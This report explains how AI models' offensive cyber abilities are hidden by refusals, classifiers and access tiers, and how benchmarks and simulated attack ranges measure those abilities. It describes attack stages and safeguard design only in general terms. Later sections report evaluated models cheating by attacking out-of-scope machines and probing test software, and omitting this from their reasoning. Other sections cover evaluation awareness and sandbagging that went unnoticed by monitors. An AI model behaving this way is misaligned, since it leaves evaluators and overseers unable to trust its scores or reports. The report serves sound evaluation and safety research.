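# What AI models can and may do in offensive cybersecurity: limits, safeguards and restricted access

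## Why might an AI model fail to carry out a cyber operation?

Offensive cybersecurity means breaking into computer systems. Criminals and intelligence services do it to steal, spy or sabotage, while security professionals do it with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before others do. The work long depended on scarce human skill, but large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of it. Given a command line and a few other tools, a model can work as an agent, issuing a command, reading the output and choosing the next step, sometimes for hours. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the model can discover flaws that nobody knew about in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, with no human directing it along the way.

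An ordinary customer who asks Astra to break into something should not expect to see that ability. When a model fails at such a task, it may lack the skill, its developer may have trained it to refuse, a separate filter may have blocked the request or the answer, or the developer may offer the version that would comply only to customers it has vetted. These causes can look much the same to the user. Anyone who mistakes a refusal for inability will underestimate what the same model could do for someone else, while attributing every failure to safeguards means crediting the model with skills it does not have.

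### The stages of an operation

A cyber operation is a planned series of steps against computer systems to gain access, take data or cause damage. Accounts divide these steps differently, but the order is roughly the same. The attacker begins with reconnaissance, learning what machines and software the target runs and how they connect, and then gains a foothold, often on a machine of little value. A foothold usually gives the attacker only an ordinary user's rights, so the attacker tries to gain more privileges, ideally those of an administrator. The attacker then moves through the network from machine to machine, which is called lateral movement, to reach the goal, such as a customer database, a set of files to encrypt for ransom, or a control system to shut down. Real operations often return to earlier steps, because every new machine requires more reconnaissance.

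Several of these stages rely on a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its set-up that someone can use to break its security. To use the flaw, an attacker needs a working method, called an exploit. Developing one can be most of the work, because many bugs can crash a program but far fewer give an attacker control of it. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker when someone finds or uses it, so no fix exists yet. Many intrusions don't need a zero-day, because organisations are slow to install available fixes.

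An operation is advanced partly because it is long. Suppose it takes twenty steps, and an attacker who cannot retry gets each one right 95% of the time. The chance of completing all twenty is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99% per step, it is 82%. This is a simplification, because real attackers can retry and real steps are not independent, but it explains why two models that perform similarly on short puzzles can perform very differently on long ones. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security laboratory that tests AI models, reports a similar pattern. Astra averaged 59% on a set of long scenarios, compared with 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, while the gap on short, single tasks was smaller.

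The target matters as much as the length of the operation. A hardened target has strong, current protections, though sources differ on how strong they must be. It may have no known flaw to exploit, in which case the attacker needs a zero-day. Active defenders add to the difficulty by watching for intruders, closing off the routes an intruder has found and changing the network during the operation. A few failed attempts may end an operation against a watched machine, whereas an attacker can fail many times on an unwatched one and lose only time.

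### One request, two purposes

An organisation pays a penetration tester to attack its systems and report the results. The tester goes through the same stages as a criminal, often with the same tools, and may type the same words into an AI model, but has the client's permission. Their agreement sets a scope, which is the systems and actions the client has authorised. If the scope includes the company's web server but not its payment provider's server, a command that is allowed on the web server may be a crime on the provider's.

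A request alone doesn't show how the person will use the answer. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". The person asking may want to fix the flaws or exploit them, and the model has no direct way to check whose code it is. When Anthropic, the developer of Claude, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it also said that queries that help a security professional could be dangerous coming from a malicious user. People in the field call such requests dual use.

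Some requests are clearly malicious, such as OpenAI's example of stealing credentials (passwords and other means of logging in). Even for users with trusted access to its GPT-5.5 model, OpenAI kept blocking credential theft, stealth, malware deployment, exploitation of third parties' systems, and persistence (keeping access to a system after the first entry). But a realistic penetration test can include several of these with the client's full consent, so cautious limits also block legitimate work and turn away the people developers most want to help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

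### Four reasons for failure

The simplest reason is inability, where nothing holds the model back and it makes a proper attempt but does not succeed. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that neither Astra nor GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that OpenAI trained specifically for authorised vulnerability research, got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges. GPT-6 Cyber's failure is the stronger evidence of inability, since reluctance is a poor explanation for failure in a model trained for this work. But a failed attempt shows inability only under the conditions of that attempt, and the same model might have succeeded with better tools or a larger computing budget.

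A model may refuse a request because its developer trained it to, but this training does not necessarily remove the knowledge needed to answer. A refusal can also be partial. A model may explain a class of flaw in general terms but not provide a working exploit, and a user could easily mistake this for the limit of its skill. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it had trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. A newer model can therefore refuse more often than its predecessor while also being more capable.

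Developers run classifiers, separate automated systems that look for signs of misuse and can stop exchanges that the main model would have continued. Products handle flagged requests differently. If a classifier flags a cybersecurity request to Fable 5, the answer comes from Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and Anthropic tells the user. Someone who missed the notice could see Opus 4.8 struggle with a problem and conclude that Fable 5 had reached its limit.

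Some users lack access to a model version that would do the task, and their access determines which of the other barriers they run into. OpenAI at first gave GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers in Daybreak Red, the tier of its Daybreak access programme meant for offensive-style work, Riley reports. Customers outside that group seldom see a message naming the version that would have done the task. Instead, the general-release model refuses their request or a filter blocks it.

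Several barriers can also apply to the same task, and one can hide the next. If a model refuses at the outset, nobody learns whether a filter would have blocked its answer or whether that answer would have worked. Models can refuse tasks that they would have failed, so a refusal doesn't prove that a model is capable.

### One model under different safeguards

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 show most clearly how safeguards can limit what a model does, because both are the same underlying model. Anthropic made Fable generally available with all safeguards on, and gave Mythos to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers with the cyber safeguards lifted. Its November 2026 announcement of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 describes the newer pair the same way.

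Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are hard to tell apart in most work but differ sharply on offensive cyber tasks. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions ran without any hand-over to Opus, and the company described the two models' performance in those sessions as effectively the same. For its cyber evaluations, Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block outright, with no hand-over to Opus, and reported that Fable made no progress at all. Meanwhile, it advertised Mythos as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. Fable's result measures the effect of the classifiers under easy conditions, since nobody in the evaluations tried to get around the safeguards.

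Anthropic can also lift the safeguards for some subjects and keep them for others. It planned a programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. A researcher in that programme would have a model that helps with advanced virology but refuses to help with network security, while a Mythos user in a security firm would find the reverse. Neither user could infer the model's abilities from which requests it refused.

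OpenAI's comparisons isolate the effect of safeguards less cleanly, because its cyber models also differ from its general ones in other ways. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and the more permissive Daybreak Red. To measure the drop in refusals, OpenAI wrote a set of advanced requests involving tasks such as chaining exploits, bypassing a login and gaining privileges. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue access completed 2%, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*, and the standard version with its guardrails on completed 1.5%, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026).

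The 93-point gap between GPT-5.6-Cyber and Sol with Daybreak Blue probably reflects mostly a difference in willingness, though some of it may be skill. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.6-Cyber both to be better at specialised tasks, including finding zero-days, and to refuse less (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). But Sol was already doing well on many individual tasks in Irregular's short challenges, so its true ability is unlikely to be near 2%.

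The contrast is starker between the successor models. *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI's launch announcement of November 2026, presents a model for finding and validating exploitable vulnerabilities within the scope that researchers set. On a test named RemoteExploitBench, Astra with Daybreak Blue access reportedly refused every task, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%. (The August test also produced a 95%, but with different tasks and different models.) Astra's resulting score of zero reflects its refusals rather than its ability. Irregular tested the same two models and found them broadly comparable except on long multistep tasks, where GPT-6 Cyber did better. Vetting also comes in degrees. Daybreak Blue is itself a tier for approved defenders, but a customer who passes that check can still be refused every task of a given kind.

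### What a user can tell from outside

Few users can compare two versions of a model. Most see only the output of one, but a careful tester can still record more than pass or fail. In *Pentest Tests*, the security blogger raesene tested many models on the same scenarios and recorded whether each one refused, was blocked, ran out of time, tried and failed, or exploited the flaw. One scenario involved an etcd database left open without a login. Many organisations use etcd to store the settings of their server clusters.

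| Model | Outcome in the open-etcd scenario |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exploited |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Exploited |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not exploited |
| Claude Fable 5 | Refused |
| GPT 5.4 | Not exploited |
| GPT 5.5 | Blocked |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Timeout |

Two older Claude models had more successes than Fable 5, which Anthropic describes as far more capable than either. Counting only successes would therefore make Fable 5 look less capable than it is. Recording how each attempt ended prevents that mistake but leaves some ambiguity. A model that timed out could have been stuck or just slow. An attempt recorded as "refused" may have been blocked by the classifiers that Anthropic relies on to keep Fable 5 away from offensive work, rather than declined by the model itself. In Anthropic's standard set-up, the request would have fallen back to Opus 4.8, which did not complete the task in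 the same series.

A model's statement that it cannot carry out a cyber operation is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. "I can't help with that" can mean either inability or refusal, and models learn in training to use such phrases to refuse politely. Their descriptions of their own abilities are also unreliable, because they come largely from text written before the model was tested. A model may also have no information about a classifier that sits between it and the user. A better test is to give the same task to a version with the refusals and filters removed, supply proper tools and enough time, and see whether the exploit works.

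## How is a model's offensive cyber ability measured?

An evaluator has to choose a task, a budget and a rule for what counts as success, and each choice can change the result a great deal, even with the model's refusals and filters switched off. Tests range from short puzzles to attacks on real software. The more realistic ones usually take longer, cost more and are harder to score.

### Puzzles and simulated networks

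In a capture-the-flag task, the evaluator hides a string of characters, called the flag, behind a security weakness, and the model has to recover the flag. Scoring is easy because the model either submits the right string or doesn't. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, grades its tasks from beginner to expert. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access Anthropic model, succeeded on them 73% of the time.

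A high score shows that a model has particular skills, such as working out what a compiled program does. It is weaker evidence that the model can carry out a whole operation, so evaluators also build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model must complete an attack from start to finish. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to the takeover of a corporate network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Evaluators can measure partial progress by counting completed steps as well as completed attacks.

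The ranges AISI used for Mythos Preview had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker has already entered. Mythos Preview did not finish a second range, which AISI had built around industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

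### Turning a known flaw into an exploit

Two benchmarks from May 2026, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, test only whether a model can turn a flaw that others have already found into a working exploit, which is a difficult stage of an attack.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description and the fix, but no working attack. The benchmark grades 16 separate achievements in five tiers. The model first has to reach the faulty code and then trigger the bug. Next it gains limited control of memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain an attack, and then reaches memory outside the sandbox. In the top tier, it runs code of its own choosing. The grader checks the later tiers with secret values that change on every run, so a model gets no credit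 for merely claiming success or for reusing a number that worked in an earlier run.

This grading shows how far each model gets. With a basic set-up and a limit of 300 turns (a turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool), all nine models reached the faulty code for at least 38 of the 41 flaws. Only Mythos Preview ran its own code, which it did for 18 flaws. On a pass-or-fail test, Claude Opus 4.7 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 would both have scored zero, although Opus triggered 24 of the flaws and Haiku triggered 5.

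*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is broader but gives no partial credit. Its 898 tasks are built from real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system). With standard defences off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. When the researchers reran the solved tasks with the defences on, the counts fell to 45 and 21, so the first results alone would badly overstate what the models could do to a protected target.

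A task counts as solved only if the model used the flaw it was assigned, which excludes another 90 flags that GPT-5.5 captured by other routes, often through a more useful flaw nearby. The strict count suits a defender who wants to know how dangerous a particular flaw is, but the full total of 210 flags better indicates how much GPT-5.5 would help an attacker, who can use any flaw that works.

Neither benchmark covers everything an attacker needs to do. Lee and Brumley did not test whether a model can make an exploit reliable on an unknown software version or hide it from security tools. Wang and colleagues' benchmark has no Windows or phone targets, and some of the software flaws it includes may be impossible to exploit, in which case no model could score 100%.

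### Real software and real people

Some tests, such as those in Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, use current software with no planted flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an especially demanding test of this kind, in which OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. The experts could monitor safety and check the results but could not offer ideas. Astra had a working browser exploit after 29 hours, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to the public release.

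Tests like this closely resemble an attacker's real work, and a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. But outsiders can't repeat the tests, because OpenAI withheld the product names and methods to protect users whose systems are still unpatched. A failure is also hard to interpret, since the evaluator doesn't know whether the software contained a flaw that anyone could have exploited in the time allowed.

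Another approach is to measure uplift, how much more people achieve with a model than without one. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the UK institute commissioned the research organisation RAND to run. RAND gave 157 participants three chains of attack tasks and let half the participants use AI models. Most differences in completion between the two groups were too small to be statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI access raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technically skilled participants' by 5. Half of the AI users ran into refusals, so the trial measured the models together with their safeguards.

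The trial ended in January 2026, and its results were soon out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running two publicly available models, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour with simple instructions. The whole set cost less than $20. Participants in the trial had used AI as a chatbot and carried out the steps themselves, so their modest gains are weak evidence of what a novice can do with an agent that carries out the attack. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that another had left on the target, so evaluators need to reset their machines between runs.

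Competitions provide larger samples but weaker comparisons. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* covers a 72-hour contest in which 120 teams using AI agents completed significantly more of the challenges than 958 human-only teams. Teams registered in one category or the other, so some of the gap may reflect who chose to enter with AI.

### How elicitation changes the score

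Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to bring out a model's full ability. A large part of it is the computing budget, which evaluators often count in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the budget. A run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, so an attacker could easily afford more computing than many evaluators had allowed.

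The effect is larger when evaluators express ability as a time horizon, which is how long a human would need for the tasks a model completes at a set success rate. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the most capable models have a horizon, at an 80% success rate, of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low cap cuts off the longest ones first. AISI still uses the 2.5-million cap to track progress because, without it, the models solve too many tasks for the institute to calculate a horizon. The capped figure is useful for comparing models but understates what an attacker could get from them.

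Extra time helps some models more than others. When Wang and colleagues extended their time limit to six hours, Claude Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. A short test can therefore understate the gap between a strong model and a weaker one.

Tools and prompting also affect scores, and identical conditions may not suit every model equally. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 gained limited control of memory for 13 flaws with the basic set-up and for 20 with OpenAI's own coding tool, at about a fifth of the cost. Automatic reminders to keep working and submit partial results raised its count to 22. The same reminders cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's count from 16 to 8, and many more of its runs ended early in technical failures.

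Models solve more tasks when given more attempts, but the gain depends on the model and the tasks. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how programs function without their source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had had an independent 55.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved about 96% within four (1 − 0.441^4). Its failures must therefore have been concentrated in tasks it could rarely or never solve. The four-attempt score is more relevant when an attacker can retry freely, and the single-attempt score is more relevant when a defender is watching closely.

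Safeguards can outweigh all of these effects. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5's successes on ExploitGym fell from 120 to none, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it had used any tools. Wang and colleagues obtained their main results through access programmes that removed the filters but not the models' trained refusals. GPT-5.4 still declined 36 tasks, so even a score labelled "safeguards off" can understate ability.

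### Contamination and saturation: the case of GPT-6 Astra

A benchmark is contaminated if a model's training data included the tasks or material that gives away their solutions. It is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between strong models. OpenAI retired its internal capture-the-flag set for that reason. ExploitBench became saturated in under four months, when Astra scored 100%.

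OpenAI warned that contamination may have inflated that score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different, already public flaw from the following year and used it to run its own code. An attacker could benefit from such recall, but the result did not show that Astra could exploit the assigned flaw.

To reduce the problem, OpenAI built an internal version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. The system card describes this test, and the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 39.0%.

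| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 older flaws | 100% | 78.5% |
| Internal version, 20 flaws from June–August 2026 | 39.0% | 5.5% (11.5% with looser limits) |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| SRE-Bench, four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |

The 61-point drop can't be attributed to contamination alone, because OpenAI changed more than the age of the flaws. The 100% score combines five attempts at each flaw and allows partial credit, while the 39.0% counts only full code execution. The 39.0% must also be an average over several attempts or targets, since a single pass-or-fail result for each of the 20 flaws would give a multiple of 5%. The newer test includes official Chrome releases as well as V8 on its own, and OpenAI says that some of the flaws may not allow code execution. Isolating the effect of contamination would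 require running the old flaws under the new rules.

Sol's score fell even more steeply, to 5.5%, which OpenAI attributes to the 300-turn limit. The newer test can still show differences between models, which the original no longer does for Astra and its successors. The newer test may also understate Astra's ability, since Astra found and used two zero-days during it. SRE-Bench, built from privately written programs to avoid contamination, leaves little room to show such differences, because OpenAI had only just adopted it when Astra solved nearly everything in it within four attempts.

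### Models that break the rules

A cyber test is an invitation to hack, but only within a scope. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported how often models went outside it. The institute counted an action as cheating if it was out of scope or against the rules and served as a shortcut to the goal, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. An automated monitor, itself a language model, read through the records of each run. All five models made such attempts, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the share of runs affected:

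| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not part of the task, and probed the testing software for the answer. The figures include failed attempts, and they are lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. Small differences in the ranking mean little. For example, GPT-5.4's figure, based on 67 of 475 runs, has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and its rate of cheating.

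Asking a model afterwards doesn't reliably show whether it cheated. Models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. The institute checks transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability score and, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated its published results. That protection depends on reviewers catching every case, and it slows testing.

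When cheating is common on the hardest tasks, a score can become almost meaningless. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks at a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours when they were discarded (95% confidence interval: 13 to 11,400 hours), and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes, which is beyond the range that METR's tasks can reliably measure. The tasks were not cyberattacks, but a cyber evaluator must also choose how to count a run in which the model finds an unintended route to the flag.

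### Evaluation awareness

Models can also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* includes offensive cyber tests among the measurements it could make less reliable. A model could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and so look safer than it is. It could also score higher if it treats an artificial target as harmless and attempts an attack that it would refuse to launch against a real company.

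Most of the direct evidence concerns models' behaviour rather than their skill. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited models' written reasoning. Removing passages in which a model noted that it was being tested increased its covert misbehaviour, and inserting such passages decreased it. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without its monitors noticing when testers pushed it to evade them. This shows that Astra can hide its skill, but not that it does so unprompted in cyber tests.

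Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but they will miss any suspicion it doesn't write down. An overview on the forum LessWrong, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, describes a shift towards unwritten suspicion and suggests that training may have taught some models to produce reasoning that looks good to a monitor.

### How much a few attempts can show

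Long tests are expensive, so evaluators often run them only a handful of times. AISI warns that its own samples are large enough to show that bigger budgets help but too small to pin down true success rates. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, for an observed rate of 30%. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty, contains every true rate p that satisfies

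|0.30 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/10).

That gives a 95% interval from about 11% to 60%, so ten attempts are too few to tell whether the model succeeds more often than it fails.

Comparisons between models are just as uncertain. Suppose a second model completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, twice the first model's rate. By Fisher's exact test, two equally capable models would show a difference at least that large about 37% of the time by chance alone.

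A model that succeeds in all 12 of its attempts could still have a true success rate as low as about 78%, the lower bound at one-sided 95% confidence (the p for which p^12 = 0.05). By the same reasoning, a model that fails all ten of its attempts could have a true success rate of up to 26%. These figures assume independent attempts under identical conditions.

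## How far do the strongest models get in simulated attacks?

Before April 2026, no model AISI had tested could carry out a full attack on one of its cyber ranges. In November, two OpenAI models did so in every completed run of a new range that AISI had built to be much harder. AISI reported on three ranges during the year. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are networks with few defences and a weak route left for the model to find, while Zero Energy has many defences and no deliberate way in.

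### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

According to The Decoder, AISI's 32-step range The Last Ones simulates a company network of around 20 machines across four subnets, or partly separated sections of the network. The model starts inside the network without login credentials and has to reach a protected database.

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps overall. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed it. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of the gap between the two models therefore comes from the three complete runs. The token limit may also explain some of the failures, since Mythos Preview was still improving as it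 approached the limit.

GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the range, in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert-level single tasks, close to Mythos Preview's 68.6% in that round of testing.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported new results for both models. GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in its development) completed 6 of 10. With only ten attempts each time, neither change from the earlier results is strong evidence of improvement by itself.

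The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs machinery in a plant. It has far fewer steps than The Last Ones, yet models took longer to solve it, so the number of steps doesn't reliably indicate how hard a range is. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT part, but the later completions show that a model can get through both the IT and industrial parts, at least when nobody is defending them.

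The improved checkpoint had the same product name as the version AISI had tested in April. A developer can make a model noticeably stronger without announcing a new one, so anyone who relies on a published evaluation needs to know which version the evaluator used.

By May, AISI's shorter tasks were of little use for measuring the strongest models. Six of them take a human expert at least eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even under a tight cap of 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. It revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. With so few long tasks, AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or a new, faster trend. It needed harder tests and said it was building ranges with active defences.

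### How AISI built Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises British organisations on security, helped review the design. The work took five months.

The institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), presents Zero Energy as a test of whether models can find and exploit a route through a network built without an intentional one. The designers drew up a threat model, a structured account of who might attack the network and how, and experts reviewed the security design. AISI knew that The Last Ones contained a route because it had put one there, but it had no such guarantee for Zero Energy. If every model had failed, it would have been unclear whether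 the models were too weak or the network had no usable opening.

The fictional company's network has three separately managed parts, for corporate systems, administration and research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of its protections. Administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated machine, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and endpoint protection automatically watches individual machines for malicious activity. The models had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part. AISI gave them no guidance beyond that goal and no internet access.

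### Zero Energy's results

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released in November, solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed in every run.

| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
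|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first results | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May results | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
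| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

No model in the table attempted both Zero Energy and an older range, so the figures don't show progress on a single test. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot quantify the difference. It tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, so the results don't show how Anthropic's or Google's best models would have done. AISI expects to add other developers' models later.

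There were too few runs to distinguish the two Astra models by success rate, but they differ in time and cost. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median solve took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI cut the time by almost two-thirds and the cost by about three-fifths in the roughly two months between releases.

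GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI had allowed each model on The Last Ones. At least half of its solves would therefore have fitted within the older limit, so its success did not depend on an unusually large amount of computing. The $168 cost covers only the use of the model. An attacker would also have to get hold of a version without safeguards, which is likely to be a much bigger obstacle than the cost.

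Headlines focused on the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Some coverage compared that time with the five months AISI had spent building the range, but as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, building a test and passing it are different tasks. The comparison does not show how long a skilled human team would have needed to break in.

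GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret because AISI says the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Still, the contrast is large for models released about two months apart, and it fits Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra's lead over Sol was wider on long scenarios than on short tasks.

Both Astra models also did what AISI calls original and experimental security research, which it had not seen in its ranges before. They formed and tested hypotheses about the systems, combined what they learned, and built or repaired their own tools. The design of the ranges may be part of the reason this was new, since a model that can find a planted weakness has less need for original research. But Sol had the same need on Zero Energy and did not succeed, so range design cannot be the whole explanation.

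AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy on the day of publication, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI raised its forecasts repeatedly during 2026 and says it sees no evidence of the acceleration slowing.

### What made the test easier

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do with either Astra model. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the company then launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber help and extra vetting for anyone wanting broader access.

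A configuration mistake in the range also helped the models. AISI had meant them to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but the error let them reach internal systems from the start. They still had no login credentials. AISI says they in effect began from "assumed compromise", the position of an attacker who already has a foothold.

This limits what the result shows about breaking into a company from outside. It matters less for the comparison with The Last Ones, where the models also started inside the network. An attacker can often get a foothold in other ways, such as by tricking an employee into giving up a password. After that, the strength of the internal defences matters most. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version of the range.

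Zero Energy also lacked some protections that a well-run company might have. AISI turned off a group of Windows security features that did not work well on the range's virtual machines, and the systems had only the security updates available before September 2026. It is unclear how much difference this made. The missing features could matter a great deal, as standard defences did on ExploitGym. The older updates are less unrealistic, because many organisations install updates months late.

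The most important thing missing from the simulations is probably defenders. In April, AISI said future ranges would include endpoint detection, active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has automated endpoint protection, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. A security team that noticed the attack could have disconnected a machine, reset passwords or blocked the model's route, and the model would have had to start again against people who knew it was there. AISI therefore says the results don't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage on a live network.

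The long running times make this gap more serious. GPT-6 Astra's median solve took almost two days, which would give an alert security team many chances to notice it. GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours. An attack of that length that started at 6 p.m. would finish at about 9:30 the next morning, so a company whose staff check alerts only during office hours might see it too late.

Other simplifications could have helped or hindered the models. The network is smaller than most companies' and has no cloud systems, which AISI calls unusual today, and no real users or forgotten old equipment. A model is less likely to get lost in such a network, but it also has fewer openings to find. Real employees make mistakes that an intruder can use, and old equipment is often the weakest part of a network. Some real companies may therefore be easier targets than Zero Energy, even though they are larger and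 more complicated.

The range also tested attacks only up to the point of gaining control of the research systems. That is a serious breach, but a thief would still have to find the valuable data and get it out, and a saboteur would still have to cause the damage.

### Why AISI calls the result a floor

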